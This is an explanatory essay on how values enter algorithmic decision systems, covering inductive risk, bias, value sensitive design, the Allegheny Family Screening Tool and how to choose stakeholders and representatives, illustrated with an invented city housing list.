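# Values and Stakeholder Participation in the Design of Algorithmic Decision and Control Systems

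## What it means for a decision system to carry values

An algorithmic decision system is software that scores, ranks, flags or allocates, either on its own or as advice to an official. Banks use it to sort loan applications, hospitals to order waiting lists, and tax offices to pick returns for audit. A control system repeatedly measures and adjusts a process, as a traffic signal does when it holds the green light longer for a long queue. Designers of both kinds of system have to answer questions that measurement cannot settle, such as whose waiting time counts for more or which of two mistakes is worse. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, borrow a working definition of values from the design literature: properties of things and states of affairs that people care about and try to attain. Examples include safety, privacy, fairness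 and a short queue. A system carries values when its designers' answers to such design questions shape what it does to people. Nearly all systems carry values in this sense, though how much it matters varies greatly.

Suppose a city has 4,000 households on its list for public housing and about 500 flats to give out each year. The city buys software that gives every household a score between 0 and 1, and officials offer flats to the households with the highest scores first.

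Before the system could score applicants, its designers had to choose a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. The city wants to house those in greatest need, but its records don't measure need directly. The designers therefore used whether a household entered a homeless shelter within twelve months as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for need. As a result, a mother who would take her children to stay with her sister rather than go to a shelter appears to have little need. The designers also had to choose the data. Each past applicant is given a label, either "entered a shelter" or "did not". If most of the city's shelters admitted only men in the years on record, the model will learn to predict that women are unlikely to enter a shelter, and women will wrongly appear to be at low risk.

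The council also wants to favor households that have waited longer, so the system needs weights. A weight is a number that sets how much one goal counts against the others in the objective function, the formula the system should maximize or minimize. Suppose household A has a risk of 0.6 and one year on the list, household B has a risk of 0.3 and eight years, and ten years of waiting count as 1. With weight *w* on risk and 1 − *w* on waiting, A scores 0.6*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) and B scores 0.3*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*). They tie at *w* = 0.7. A gets the flat if *w* is higher, and B gets it if *w* is lower. The council can't determine from the city's records which side of 0.7 is right.

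The city also assigns a caseworker to every household whose score is above a threshold. A high threshold produces more false negatives (households passed over that end up in a shelter), and a low one produces more false positives (households flagged that would have managed). Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. Someone also has to choose how to test the model. If one household in twenty enters a shelter, a model that flags nobody is right 95 per cent of the time, which is why Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, rejects plain accuracy as a measure for problems of this kind.

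The city would have a small control system if it let the software check caseworkers' workloads every month and move the threshold to keep them at forty cases each, a target that somebody chose. Households in the same danger might then get help in May but not in December.

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives a similar list for optimisation in general, the search for the best option under a formula. Two entries that are easy to miss are the constraints and the decision variable. Constraints are limits the system may not cross, even if crossing them would improve its result on the objective. They often set an ethical minimum, such as a fixed share of ground-floor flats for wheelchair users. The decision variable is whatever the software can vary, here the order of 4,000 households. The software can't vary the number of flats, so no run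 could show that the city ought to build more.

### Can the model itself stay neutral?

A vendor may accept all this and still hold that value judgments belong to the council and the model handles only facts. Philosophers of science call the general form of this position the value-free ideal. On this view, social and ethical values may guide which questions scientists study and how society uses the answers, but only epistemic values (those that bear on truth, such as accuracy) should guide the reasoning in between.

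Rudner made the classic argument against the ideal of value-free science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He thought it too weak to object that scientists choose their problems by their values, because a defender of the ideal can call that choice pre-scientific. He focused instead on the acceptance of hypotheses, which he took to be part of science on any account. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and the strength required depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison requires very high confidence, much higher than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The 5 per cent significance level used by convention in statistics is also a decision about how much error to tolerate.

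Carl Hempel gave the name inductive risk to the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found that this risk arises well before the final decision about a hypothesis. Her example is a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists judged the rats' liver slides for the original study, again for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and again for the paper industry in 1990, and the tumour counts differed each time. The 1990 panel of seven could not agree and settled slides by majority vote. Calling every borderline slide harmless makes dioxin look safer and regulation laxer, while calling them all malignant has the opposite effect. A regulator who reads only the resulting table cannot undo those judgements. Labels in a training set are much like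 slide readings in this respect.

In Douglas's account, the consequences of error bear on how much evidence to demand but never count as evidence themselves. They need little consideration where a mistake is very unlikely or would harm nobody outside the field.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered Rudner by denying that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a sample from a batch of polio vaccine has tested clean. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs a different degree of confidence in the rest of the batch than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, so no single verdict on the batch can serve both. To illustrate with invented numbers, let the probability that the batch is clean be 0.99, and let a successful inoculation have a value of 1 and an infection a value of −1,000 for the child and −20 for the monkey. The doctor's expected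 value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, and the vet's is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79. So the doctor should refuse and the vet should go ahead, even though the probability is the same. On Jeffrey's view, the scientist should report the probability and leave the doctor and the vet to weigh the consequences.

Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that reporting the probability as *p* means accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*, which raises the same question again. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection among the weightiest against his view. In *Values in Machine Learning*, a December 2025 draft, Sterkenburg notes that later readers have portrayed Jeffrey as more confident than he was. Jeffrey said the argument seemed to drive him to the position that scientists report probabilities, and he saw "great difficulties" in that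 position.

### What a bare score already contains

Jeffrey's division of labour seems well suited to machine learning. The vendor delivers a score, such as 0.31 for a household, and the city decides how to act on it. People who answer to voters, rather than the vendor, then set the threshold, and another city can set a different one.

But Jeffrey's doctor and vet were both asking whether the batch held live virus. The 0.31 is the probability of entering a shelter within twelve months, so a council worried about children in overcrowded rooms cannot answer its question by changing the threshold, however carefully the vendor computed the number. The score also carries over any distortion in the labels caused by the shelters being men-only.

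The loss function is a harder case. It measures how far a model's outputs fall from the labels, and training tries to minimize it. Karaca shows that modellers who build yes-or-no classifiers often include judgments about how bad each kind of error is in this step. A bank that mainly wants to avoid bad loans will therefore get a different model from the same records than a bank that mainly wants to avoid turning away good customers. A city that buys a score made this way also gets someone's judgment about the errors, and if it sets its own threshold with the same concern in mind, it may count that concern twice. A vendor can avoid much of this by using a loss that treats both errors alike and is lowest on average when the model outputs the true probabilities. Jeffrey's reply then mostly holds, but not completely, because a model of limited complexity trained on limited records will get some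 kinds of household wrong more often than others, and the choice of loss affects which. Karaca also defends part of the value-free picture, arguing that once the modellers have fixed the test data and the metric, comparing predictions with labels is a factual matter that values should not influence.

Sterkenburg instead treats the output and the loss as part of stating the learning problem, before any inference starts. He thinks some arguments move too quickly from incomplete evidence to the conclusion that the algorithm contains values, since a designer may pick a family of models simply because it is likely to be accurate in that domain. This is a fair correction to the idea that every line of a machine-learning system expresses an ethical choice. But it does little to excuse the vendor, because the household gets the result of the whole process, and Sterkenburg grants that stating the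 problem and solving it are hard to separate in real systems. In his example, a 1989 program for reading handwritten digits, the designers used squared error as the loss because their training method could not work with a plain count of mistakes.

It is also unclear what 0.31 means for one household, which will either enter a shelter or not. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) points out that nobody observes the error in an individual probability. Two models with equally good test results can give the same household different scores, and treating either score as the household's true risk obscures the choices that produced it.

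Conclusions from test results carry inductive risk as well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes in which the models scored poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, society may forgo policies that would have worked. If they wrongly conclude that the outcomes are easy to predict, public money goes to algorithms that fail the people they should help.

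Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, while Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* offers a new defence of Jeffrey. Dressel's *Inductive risk* (2022) takes a middle position, arguing that an ideal reasoner need not make value judgments in a way that defeats the value-free ideal, but ought to use them in some cases. The dispute has limited bearing on the housing score, because even if Jeffrey were entirely right, only the step from a given target, labels and loss to a probability would be free of value judgments.

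### Bias as a special case

Saying that a system carries values is not an accusation, unlike calling it biased. In *Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) examined 17 systems and reserved the term "biased" for those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes random errors that could affect anyone, as well as systematic differences that are fair, such as ground-floor priority for wheelchair users.

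"Bias in Computer Systems" sorts bias by where it comes from. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who commission and build the system, and it would exist without the software. If landlords complain more readily about foreign tenants, a model trained on the city's complaint records will learn that pattern. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from forcing human affairs into formal terms. For example, software that breaks ties alphabetically puts applicants with names late in the alphabet at a disadvantage. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the population or public knowledge changes, or when the users differ from those the designers had in mind. The city's tenant scores might be fair until a thousand refugees arrive with no rental history to score. Knowing the kind of bias helps in choosing a remedy. Better code can fix the tie-breaking rule but not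 the landlords' bias, and a test before launch will probably miss the problem with refugees, so somebody has to keep checking the system while it is in use.

### From a value to a line of code

Value sensitive design is a well-known attempt to turn such observations into a working method. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing it at the University of Washington around 1990. Designers who follow it move back and forth between three kinds of investigation.

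In the conceptual investigation, designers identify the stakeholders and the values that are involved or in conflict. Housing officials, who use the system, are direct stakeholders, and applicants, who are affected by it but do not use it, are indirect stakeholders. Single parents on the list would form an affected group, meaning people whom the decisions affect in a similar way, whether or not they have organised. In the empirical investigation, designers use interviews, surveys and observation to find out what these people think and do. Elicitation is drawing out their judgments in a form that a design can use. Aggregation, a separate problem, is combining many judgments into one rule. In the technical investigation, designers ask how existing software helps or hinders the values and what they could build instead. For example, if the program does not record why a household scored low, officials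 cannot explain a refusal. Designers may also return to the conceptual investigation after the interviews, for instance if most applicants take "fair" to mean that nobody jumps the queue.

Fish and Stark discuss an objection to the method from JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, who argue that methods of this kind identify values first and apply them afterwards, as if their meaning were settled before design began. These critics would instead treat a value as a hypothesis for examining the situation at hand. Noëmi Manders-Huits has warned that the method can confuse what stakeholders prefer with what is morally right. Friedman and her co-author David Hendry have since committed the method to at least human well-being, justice and dignity, but this commitment does not settle what would make a housing list just.

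Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, proposed in 2013 a way to write down the steps in between. His hierarchy has values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. Going down, each level makes the one above more specific. Going up, each item exists for the sake of the one above it. The steps down are not deductions. Designers add content at each of them, and they owe reasons for what they add. Two designers at work on the city's list might write this:

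| Level | Danger first | Queue first |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Justice in giving out flats | Justice in giving out flats |
| Norm | The household in greatest danger gets the next flat | Among households in real danger, the one that has waited longest gets the next flat |
| Design requirement | Rank by predicted risk of entering a shelter; waiting time has weight 0 | Admit every household with a risk above 0.2, then rank by date of application |

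Household A, at a risk of 0.6, gets the flat if danger comes first, while household B, which has waited eight years, gets it if time in the queue comes first. Neither designer has made a mistake. They could also agree on the norm but disagree one level below it, if one measured danger by shelter entry and the other by overcrowding. An applicant who sees the table can point to the line she rejects, but the hierarchy contains no procedure for deciding whether she is right.

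Participatory design grew out of a dispute over who should make decisions about workplace systems. In Norway in the early 1970s, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members faced planning and control systems that management had chosen. The workers studied the systems themselves and drew up their own demands. Agreements with employers later gave them a right to information about new systems and a say in their introduction. Related projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. In the 1980s, the UTOPIA project moved from bargaining over systems to designing them. Researchers and newspaper typographers used mock-ups of future equipment to try out page layout.

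Participation in the strict sense is an arrangement through which affected people can change a decision about the system. The metalworkers could get this more easily than households on the invented city's housing list would, because they had a union, a contract and the power to stop work. The households have no organisation to bargain for them, and most do not know one another.

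## Deciding whether to build the system at all

The invented city bought its housing score before anyone had asked whether it needed one. It wanted to house the people in greatest need, and a software team could have turned that aim into many tasks other than predicting who will enter a shelter. Data scientists use the term problem formulation for turning a public or business aim into a question that a model can answer by predicting or optimising some quantity. In the same step, an organisation usually commits to having a model, often without noticing.

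### How an aim becomes a task

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a project at a large American company they call DataVector, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months. A subsidiary, CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying. The team agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance, and planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team used credit scores instead, though it had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the task became predicting who was above 500. Too many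 records lay in the range from 476 to 525, the best model did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

The team replaced "better leads" with "credit score above 500" through three substitutions, each of which looked sensible at the time. Matching borrowers to dealers would have given nearly everyone a chance with some dealer, but it would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices. The cut-off might have meant that people with scores below 500 weren't sent to any dealer, although it could also have shown dealers borrowers they were used to ignoring. Passi and Barocas don't say which is fairer. They report that the team never openly debated the ethics of the choice, which depended far more on missing data and the price of buying more.

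Suppose a welfare office wants everyone to receive the right amount. It could build a model to find recipients who are cheating, or one to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't claim them. If each model is right about 300 of every 1,000 households it flags, using the fraud model would mean sending investigators to 700 honest households, while using the other would mean sending 700 households a letter they didn't need. Yet the office could easily choose the fraud model because it will probably be simpler to build. Past investigations supply the labels, whereas the office has no files on people who never applied.

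### Seven objections to predicting people

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to predictive optimisation as a whole class of formulations. They define it as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. The definition covers the housing score but not software that applies eligibility rules written by a legislature, because people devised those rules themselves. They collected 47 likely examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight for close study, and tested seven objections against each.

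Wang and colleagues argue that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. Suppose a caseworker can help only one of two households. Her help would lower household A's risk of entering a shelter from 0.6 to 0.5, and household B's from 0.3 to 0.1. If she chooses the household with the higher risk score, she helps A and prevents 0.1 shelter entries on average, though she would prevent 0.2 by helping B. She can't learn this from the city's records, which show who entered a shelter but not what help would have changed. Decisions can also bring about the predicted outcome. For example, a judge may set high bail because of a high risk score, and the high bail can make reoffending more likely. Kleinberg and colleagues, who favour prediction, reply that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because the umbrella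 has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have not come across a real policy problem of this kind.

The next two objections concern data. Predicting a proxy such as shelter entry more accurately doesn't make it a better measure of need. Training data also rarely match the place where a system is used. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

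Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants, had access to 137 features, but a linear model with two did nearly as well. The health software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning, and a later study found 0.63. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing.)

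Wang and colleagues also doubt that engineers can repair unequal performance between groups. If an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a score that gives accurate probabilities for both cannot also give them equal false positive rates, and adjusting the software doesn't remove the causes of the difference. People also need a way to contest mistakes, which requires explanations, access to the data and staff to hear appeals, all of which reduce the savings that made the system attractive. People may also change their behavior in response to the measure. Under LYFT, a proposed score for allocating kidneys by the years of life a transplant would add, patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have weakened patients' reason to look after their kidneys.

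Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation is presumptively illegitimate, so developers should have to answer the objections before deployment, instead of critics having to prove harm afterwards. This burden is heavier for a public agency with power over someone's family than for a travel firm deciding who gets its advertisements. Many of the 56 pairings of system and objection rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to secretive developers. Showing that a system has a flaw also does not show that people would fare better without it.

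### Better than what?

Defenders of prediction point out that people already decide who gets a flat or an investigation, and that officials are biased and inconsistent too. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on public money spent on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. Each return was infinite, meaning that society gained and the government saved money overall. The World Bank's *should we evaluate more algorithms* attributes these gains to the poor performance of the "human benchmark". Ludwig and his co-authors still call for more development and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in *the benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025), thinks algorithms do better than people but not spectacularly better.

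However, an unaided official may be the wrong comparison. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that institutions seldom leave such decisions to one person's judgment. They set rules, require reasons and allow appeals, and software can weaken these protections. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, also compare algorithms with bureaucratic rules but are more hopeful about the algorithms. Rules have drawbacks too, for instance when a well-organised group gets its favoured category added to a priority list.

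The defenders' best evidence is a randomised trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial, with a sample of 4,681, gave child protection workers in a Colorado county access to a risk score for a random set of reported families. Hospital admissions of children for injury fell by 21 per cent, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Racial gaps in harm appeared to narrow, but the estimates were not statistically significant, and only 4 per cent of the sample were Black.

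The trial also bears out the objection about intervention. Workers using the score did better without investigating more high-scoring children, apparently because they considered where a visit would help. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have done worse than workers using it. The result therefore supports giving advice to a team that keeps its discretion, but offers little support for automatic decisions. The trial did not test what the same money could have achieved if spent on direct help for families.

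### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, has published an unusually full record of this stage. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) recounts that in 2014 the county's Department of Human Services asked for proposals to use predictive tools in its operations generally. The county had therefore decided to use prediction before it decided which problem to address. According to the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), it received 15 proposals and hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The team built a tool that helps workers who answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect decide whether to "screen in" a family for investigation.

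The county began using it in August 2016. The first version drew on more than 100 factors per child, from sources including jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care. One score, from 1 to 20, estimated the risk of a foster placement within two years if the county investigated, and another estimated the risk of a new report if it didn't. Workers saw the highest score of any child in the report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that guidelines strongly encouraged investigation of the highest-scoring cases. Development and evaluation cost $1,185,424. The county could point to real faults in its earlier practice. Workers had screened in 48 per cent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 per cent of those led to a placement within two years.

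Before launch, the ethicists Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill reviewed the tool and found it appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, reply that Dare and Gambrill never asked whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child. This matters because families who use public services leave records that families with private insurance do not.

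The county held six meetings about the project. Three were for "key external stakeholders and funders". For the other three, it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. In the official documents, Pandey and Saxena found service providers, advocates, foundations and a judge among the participants, but no affected families. They call this the "legibility trap", in which agencies record only the kinds of participation that cannot constrain them. The county says the feedback influenced the project throughout.

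Families had very little power over the score. It changed when their records changed, and state law requires unfounded reports to be removed after a year and 120 days. But when a technical fault produced wrong scores, the families under investigation had no way to find out or correct them. Workers could report a surprising score but not change it. In late 2018 the county stopped predicting new reports, a change that critics had reason to welcome. Its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a neighbour might have made malicious calls.

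The evaluations disagree less than the public argument might suggest. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), a summary of work by two Stanford researchers, credits the tool "and surrounding policy and practice changes" with reducing racial differences in outcomes. That wording leaves the tool's own share unclear. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, used updated county data to separate the score from the workers:

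| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap was almost the same after workers began using the tool as before, and it would have been much larger if the county had followed the score mechanically. In the first dataset, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but in the corrected dataset it was 2 points less accurate. The county still says the tool is in use.

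### What parents and workers asked for

In 2022, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues asked whether such tools should exist, a question the county had already closed with its request for proposals. For *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, they held seven design workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the American child welfare system or worked in it. Participants worried that risk models would preserve or worsen the system's problems. They suggested using data to support families and communities, and proposed remedies that needed little or no technology.

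A small group of workshop participants cannot represent every family, but their proposals address a weakness of the score. A child may score high because of abuse or because of poverty, and the model does not distinguish the two, although money or a heated flat would help only with poverty. Frontline workers in Allegheny also thought different outcomes mattered from those the tool predicts. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues compare judging the workers by the tool's targets to scoring a player at a game they are "not actually playing".

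### A procedure, and a way to say no

The Situate AI Guidebook offers public agencies a structured discussion for use before they commit to a project. Anna Kawakami and colleagues published it in 2024, having designed it with agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four agencies and three advocacy groups. Its questions fall under four headings. For the invented housing list, they might lead to a discussion like this:

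| Heading | A question for the city | Who is well placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | Do officers struggle to judge need, or do they mainly lack flats? | Housing officers, department head |
| Societal and legal considerations | Can an applicant see and correct the records behind her score? | Applicants' advocates, city lawyers |
| Data and modelling constraints | Do the records show need, or only use of shelters? | Developers, shelter staff |
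| Organisational governance | Who will check the system in its third year, and who can switch it off? | Department head, council |

The guidebook cannot make an agency listen, and a department that has already signed a contract can fill it in as a formality. The discussion therefore needs to happen before the request for proposals, while the agency is still open to not building the system. Wang and colleagues provide a tougher list of 27 questions that a developer should have to answer. They also suggest alternatives to a model, including a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or public categories like those that gave health workers and older people priority for scarce COVID-19 vaccines.

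Agencies often abandon a system late and under pressure. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) includes an Idaho program for setting disabled people's care budgets that a court found unconstitutional. Oregon dropped a tool similar to Allegheny's after published criticism, and Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, asked the city to stop its welfare check while the project was under way. An institution can also refuse earlier, as planners did when they rejected the kidney score while it was still a proposal. They did so partly because of the incentive it would have created and partly because it would have wrongly predicted which patient would live longer in 32 per cent of pairs.

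A decision not to build deserves a record as careful as a launch would get, so that the next vendor has to answer the old reasons. The city's might read:

> The council will not commission a score for the housing list. We wanted flats to go to households in real danger. We compared three options: a score that predicts shelter entry, the present points system, and a published standard of danger, with the longest-waiting household first among those who meet it. Officers told us that they can usually recognise danger but have too few flats. Applicants' advocates objected that women who stay with relatives would score low, and the developers could not correct this using our records. We adopt the published standard and will spend the software budget on two more housing officers. We will reconsider if a trial elsewhere shows that such a score prevents more homelessness than the same money spent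 on staff. The housing committee made this decision, and applicants may ask it to review the standard each year.

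## Identifying who is affected and choosing who represents them

The hypothetical council consulted applicants' advocates before it dropped its housing score, but none of the 4,000 households on the list had chosen those advocates. A public body that wants to involve people in designing a system, or in drafting a published standard like the one this council adopted, has to work out who the decision will affect and who can speak for them.

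### Making the list

Value sensitive design divides stakeholders into direct and indirect. Indirect stakeholders are easier to overlook because they do not use the system themselves. Designers can find most of them by tracing a decision from the records it is based on to the people it affects.

| Step | What it turns up for the housing list |
|---|---|
| Name everyone who enters data, reads the output or can override it | Housing officers, shelter staff, the contractor who maintains the software |
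| Follow a decision forward to those who gain, lose or live with it | The household that gets the flat, the next in line, their children, relatives who have been putting them up |
| Follow the data back to the people it describes | Past applicants, shelter residents |
| Ask who pays for each kind of error | Families wrongly passed over, officers sent on needless visits |
| Ask who should be in the records but isn't | Women staying with relatives, people who can't read the form |
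| Show the draft to some of the people on it and ask who is missing | Perhaps tenants about to lose a lease, who haven't applied yet |

One person can appear in several rows, such as an officer whose brother is on the list. Designers should split any group whose members would want different things from the system. "Single parents", for example, covers both a mother in a shelter and a mother staying with her sister, though both are in danger and only the first mother's danger appears in the records. The last step is worth repeating until it finds no one else whom the system affects in a new way.

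### Why "everyone affected" has no natural limit

Democratic theorists call the idea behind such a list the all-affected principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces it to a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Fung and Gray contrast it with theories that start from a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. Under the principle, a refugee on the housing list has a claim to be heard even if she cannot vote in the city.

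Who is affected depends on what the city decides, which in turn depends on who takes part. If only current applicants take part, nobody may propose opening the list to workers who commute from the next town, and the commuters will then seem to have nothing at stake. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, concluded that the principle of including everyone affected has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone. He accepted this result, and in *Democratically Binding* (2011) he held that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who gets a vote.

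This means that studying the system more closely won't show an official with thirty seats to fill where to set the cut-off. Somebody has to choose it for practical reasons, and should write those reasons down.

### Ranking the claims

*The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses a rule under which a person's voting weight is proportional to how much the decision affects her interests. Suppose a decision about the list matters 100 times as much to each of 4,000 applicants as to each of the city's 400,000 other adults. Applicants would have half of the total vote under this rule, compared with 1 per cent if everyone's vote counted equally. But the result depends on a ratio that no one can measure. If it were 10 instead of 100, the applicants' share would be only 9 per cent. A rival rule from Goodin and Tanasoca avoids the measurement by giving everyone the same total voting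 power to spread over decisions as they like. This disadvantages people who depend on the city for housing, benefits and care at once, because they have to divide their votes among more decisions that matter to them.

Another rule counts only people who are subject to the decision, meaning that it binds them. The resulting list is short and easy to check. It includes the mother waiting for a flat but not the sister she is staying with.

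Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, looked at three attributes: power to influence the organisation, a legitimate claim on it, and urgency. The more of these a stakeholder has, the more attention managers will pay. Four claimants come out differently under the three rules:

| Claimant | Severity of effect | Subject to the decision? | Power, legitimacy, urgency |
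|---|---|---|---|
| Mother on the list, staying with her sister | High | Yes | Legitimacy and urgency |
| Her sister | Moderate | No | Legitimacy |
| Owner of a hotel that the city rents for homeless families | High, in income | No | Power and urgency |
| Council member | Low | No | Power and legitimacy |

Mitchell and colleagues call stakeholders like the mother "dependent" because they need somebody else's power to get what they are owed. Their theory describes whom managers notice, so a city that used it to allocate seats would favour people who already have influence. It is more useful for identifying who will need help to be heard. The city could guarantee seats to people subject to the decision and invite others according to how severely it affects them.

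### The prison owner and the alien legislator

Value sensitive design defines a stakeholder as anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) illustrate a problem with this definition using an imagined tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The definition rightly includes a judge who uses the tool. But it also includes the owner of a for-profit prison, who earns more if the tool predicts too much crime, and it gives designers no reason to leave him out.

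They then imagine a "divine alien legislator", whom the people of Earth have elected to make policy but who lives light-years away and has no personal stake in what happens there. This legislator neither uses the tool nor feels its effects, so the definition excludes someone with a proper mandate to decide about it. The example is deliberately absurd because one could always reply that the tool might affect a human legislator somehow, for instance through voters' anger.

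Ajmani and colleagues propose two fixes. The first is to count only legitimate stakeholders, meaning people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, at least if he has no contract. They say it also includes the legislator, but that doesn't follow, because an election gives her authority over the system and does not show that the system owes her anything. Having authority and being owed something seem to be separate reasons for including someone. The second fix draws on critical race theory and gives priority to people from marginalised groups, so a convicted man from a racial minority ranks above the prison owner. This would not help the city choose between refugees and disabled applicants.

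Proponents of value sensitive design can also answer that designers can hear someone without giving way to him. A city might want to question the hotel owner because he profits from delay, but it shouldn't let him vote on the list.

### Resembling a group and acting for it

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished between resembling the people one represents and acting for them. A panel with the same share of wheelchair users as the city resembles it in that respect. But the wheelchair users on the panel may not know what other wheelchair users want, and nobody can dismiss them if they argue badly. A lawyer who has never used a wheelchair may act for wheelchair users very well, as long as she asks them what they want and they can replace her.

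The common ways of finding representatives supply these two things in different amounts:

| Method | Cost to the city | Whom it misses | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Low: a notice and a room | People without spare time, the language or trust in the city | The same few people come to every meeting |
| Stratified sample (a set number drawn at random from each group) | Moderate: a good population list and repeated contact | People not on the list, those who refuse, groups too small to have their own stratum | Response rates differ sharply between groups |
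| Selection by lot for a panel | High: mass invitations, pay, childcare, days of meetings | Those who decline, small groups without a quota | Volunteers look unlike the city, or one kind of member drops out |
| Advocacy group | Low: it has its own staff | Non-members, and members in the minority | Members don't recognise the position taken in their name |
| Elected or appointed representatives | Moderate: elections or appointments, then training and pay for years | People who don't vote, or whom the appointing official finds difficult | Very low turnout, or appointees who never oppose the agency |
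| Professionals speaking for clients | Low: many are already on the payroll | People who avoid the service, clients whose interests conflict with it | Clients want something else when somebody asks them |

Samples and lotteries mainly provide representatives who resemble the people affected. Advocates and elected representatives can build up knowledge and bargain for a group over months, but they may have little in common with the people at the bottom of the list. A city can combine the two approaches, for instance by letting a randomly chosen panel of applicants appoint and question an advocate.

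Professionals are the most tempting choice because they know the system and can attend during working hours. Allegheny County relied heavily on them at the meetings about its screening tool. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives an example from disability politics of the harm that can result when others speak for an affected group. Carers and relatives who spoke for autistic people often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's wishes for accommodation and less stigma were ignored.

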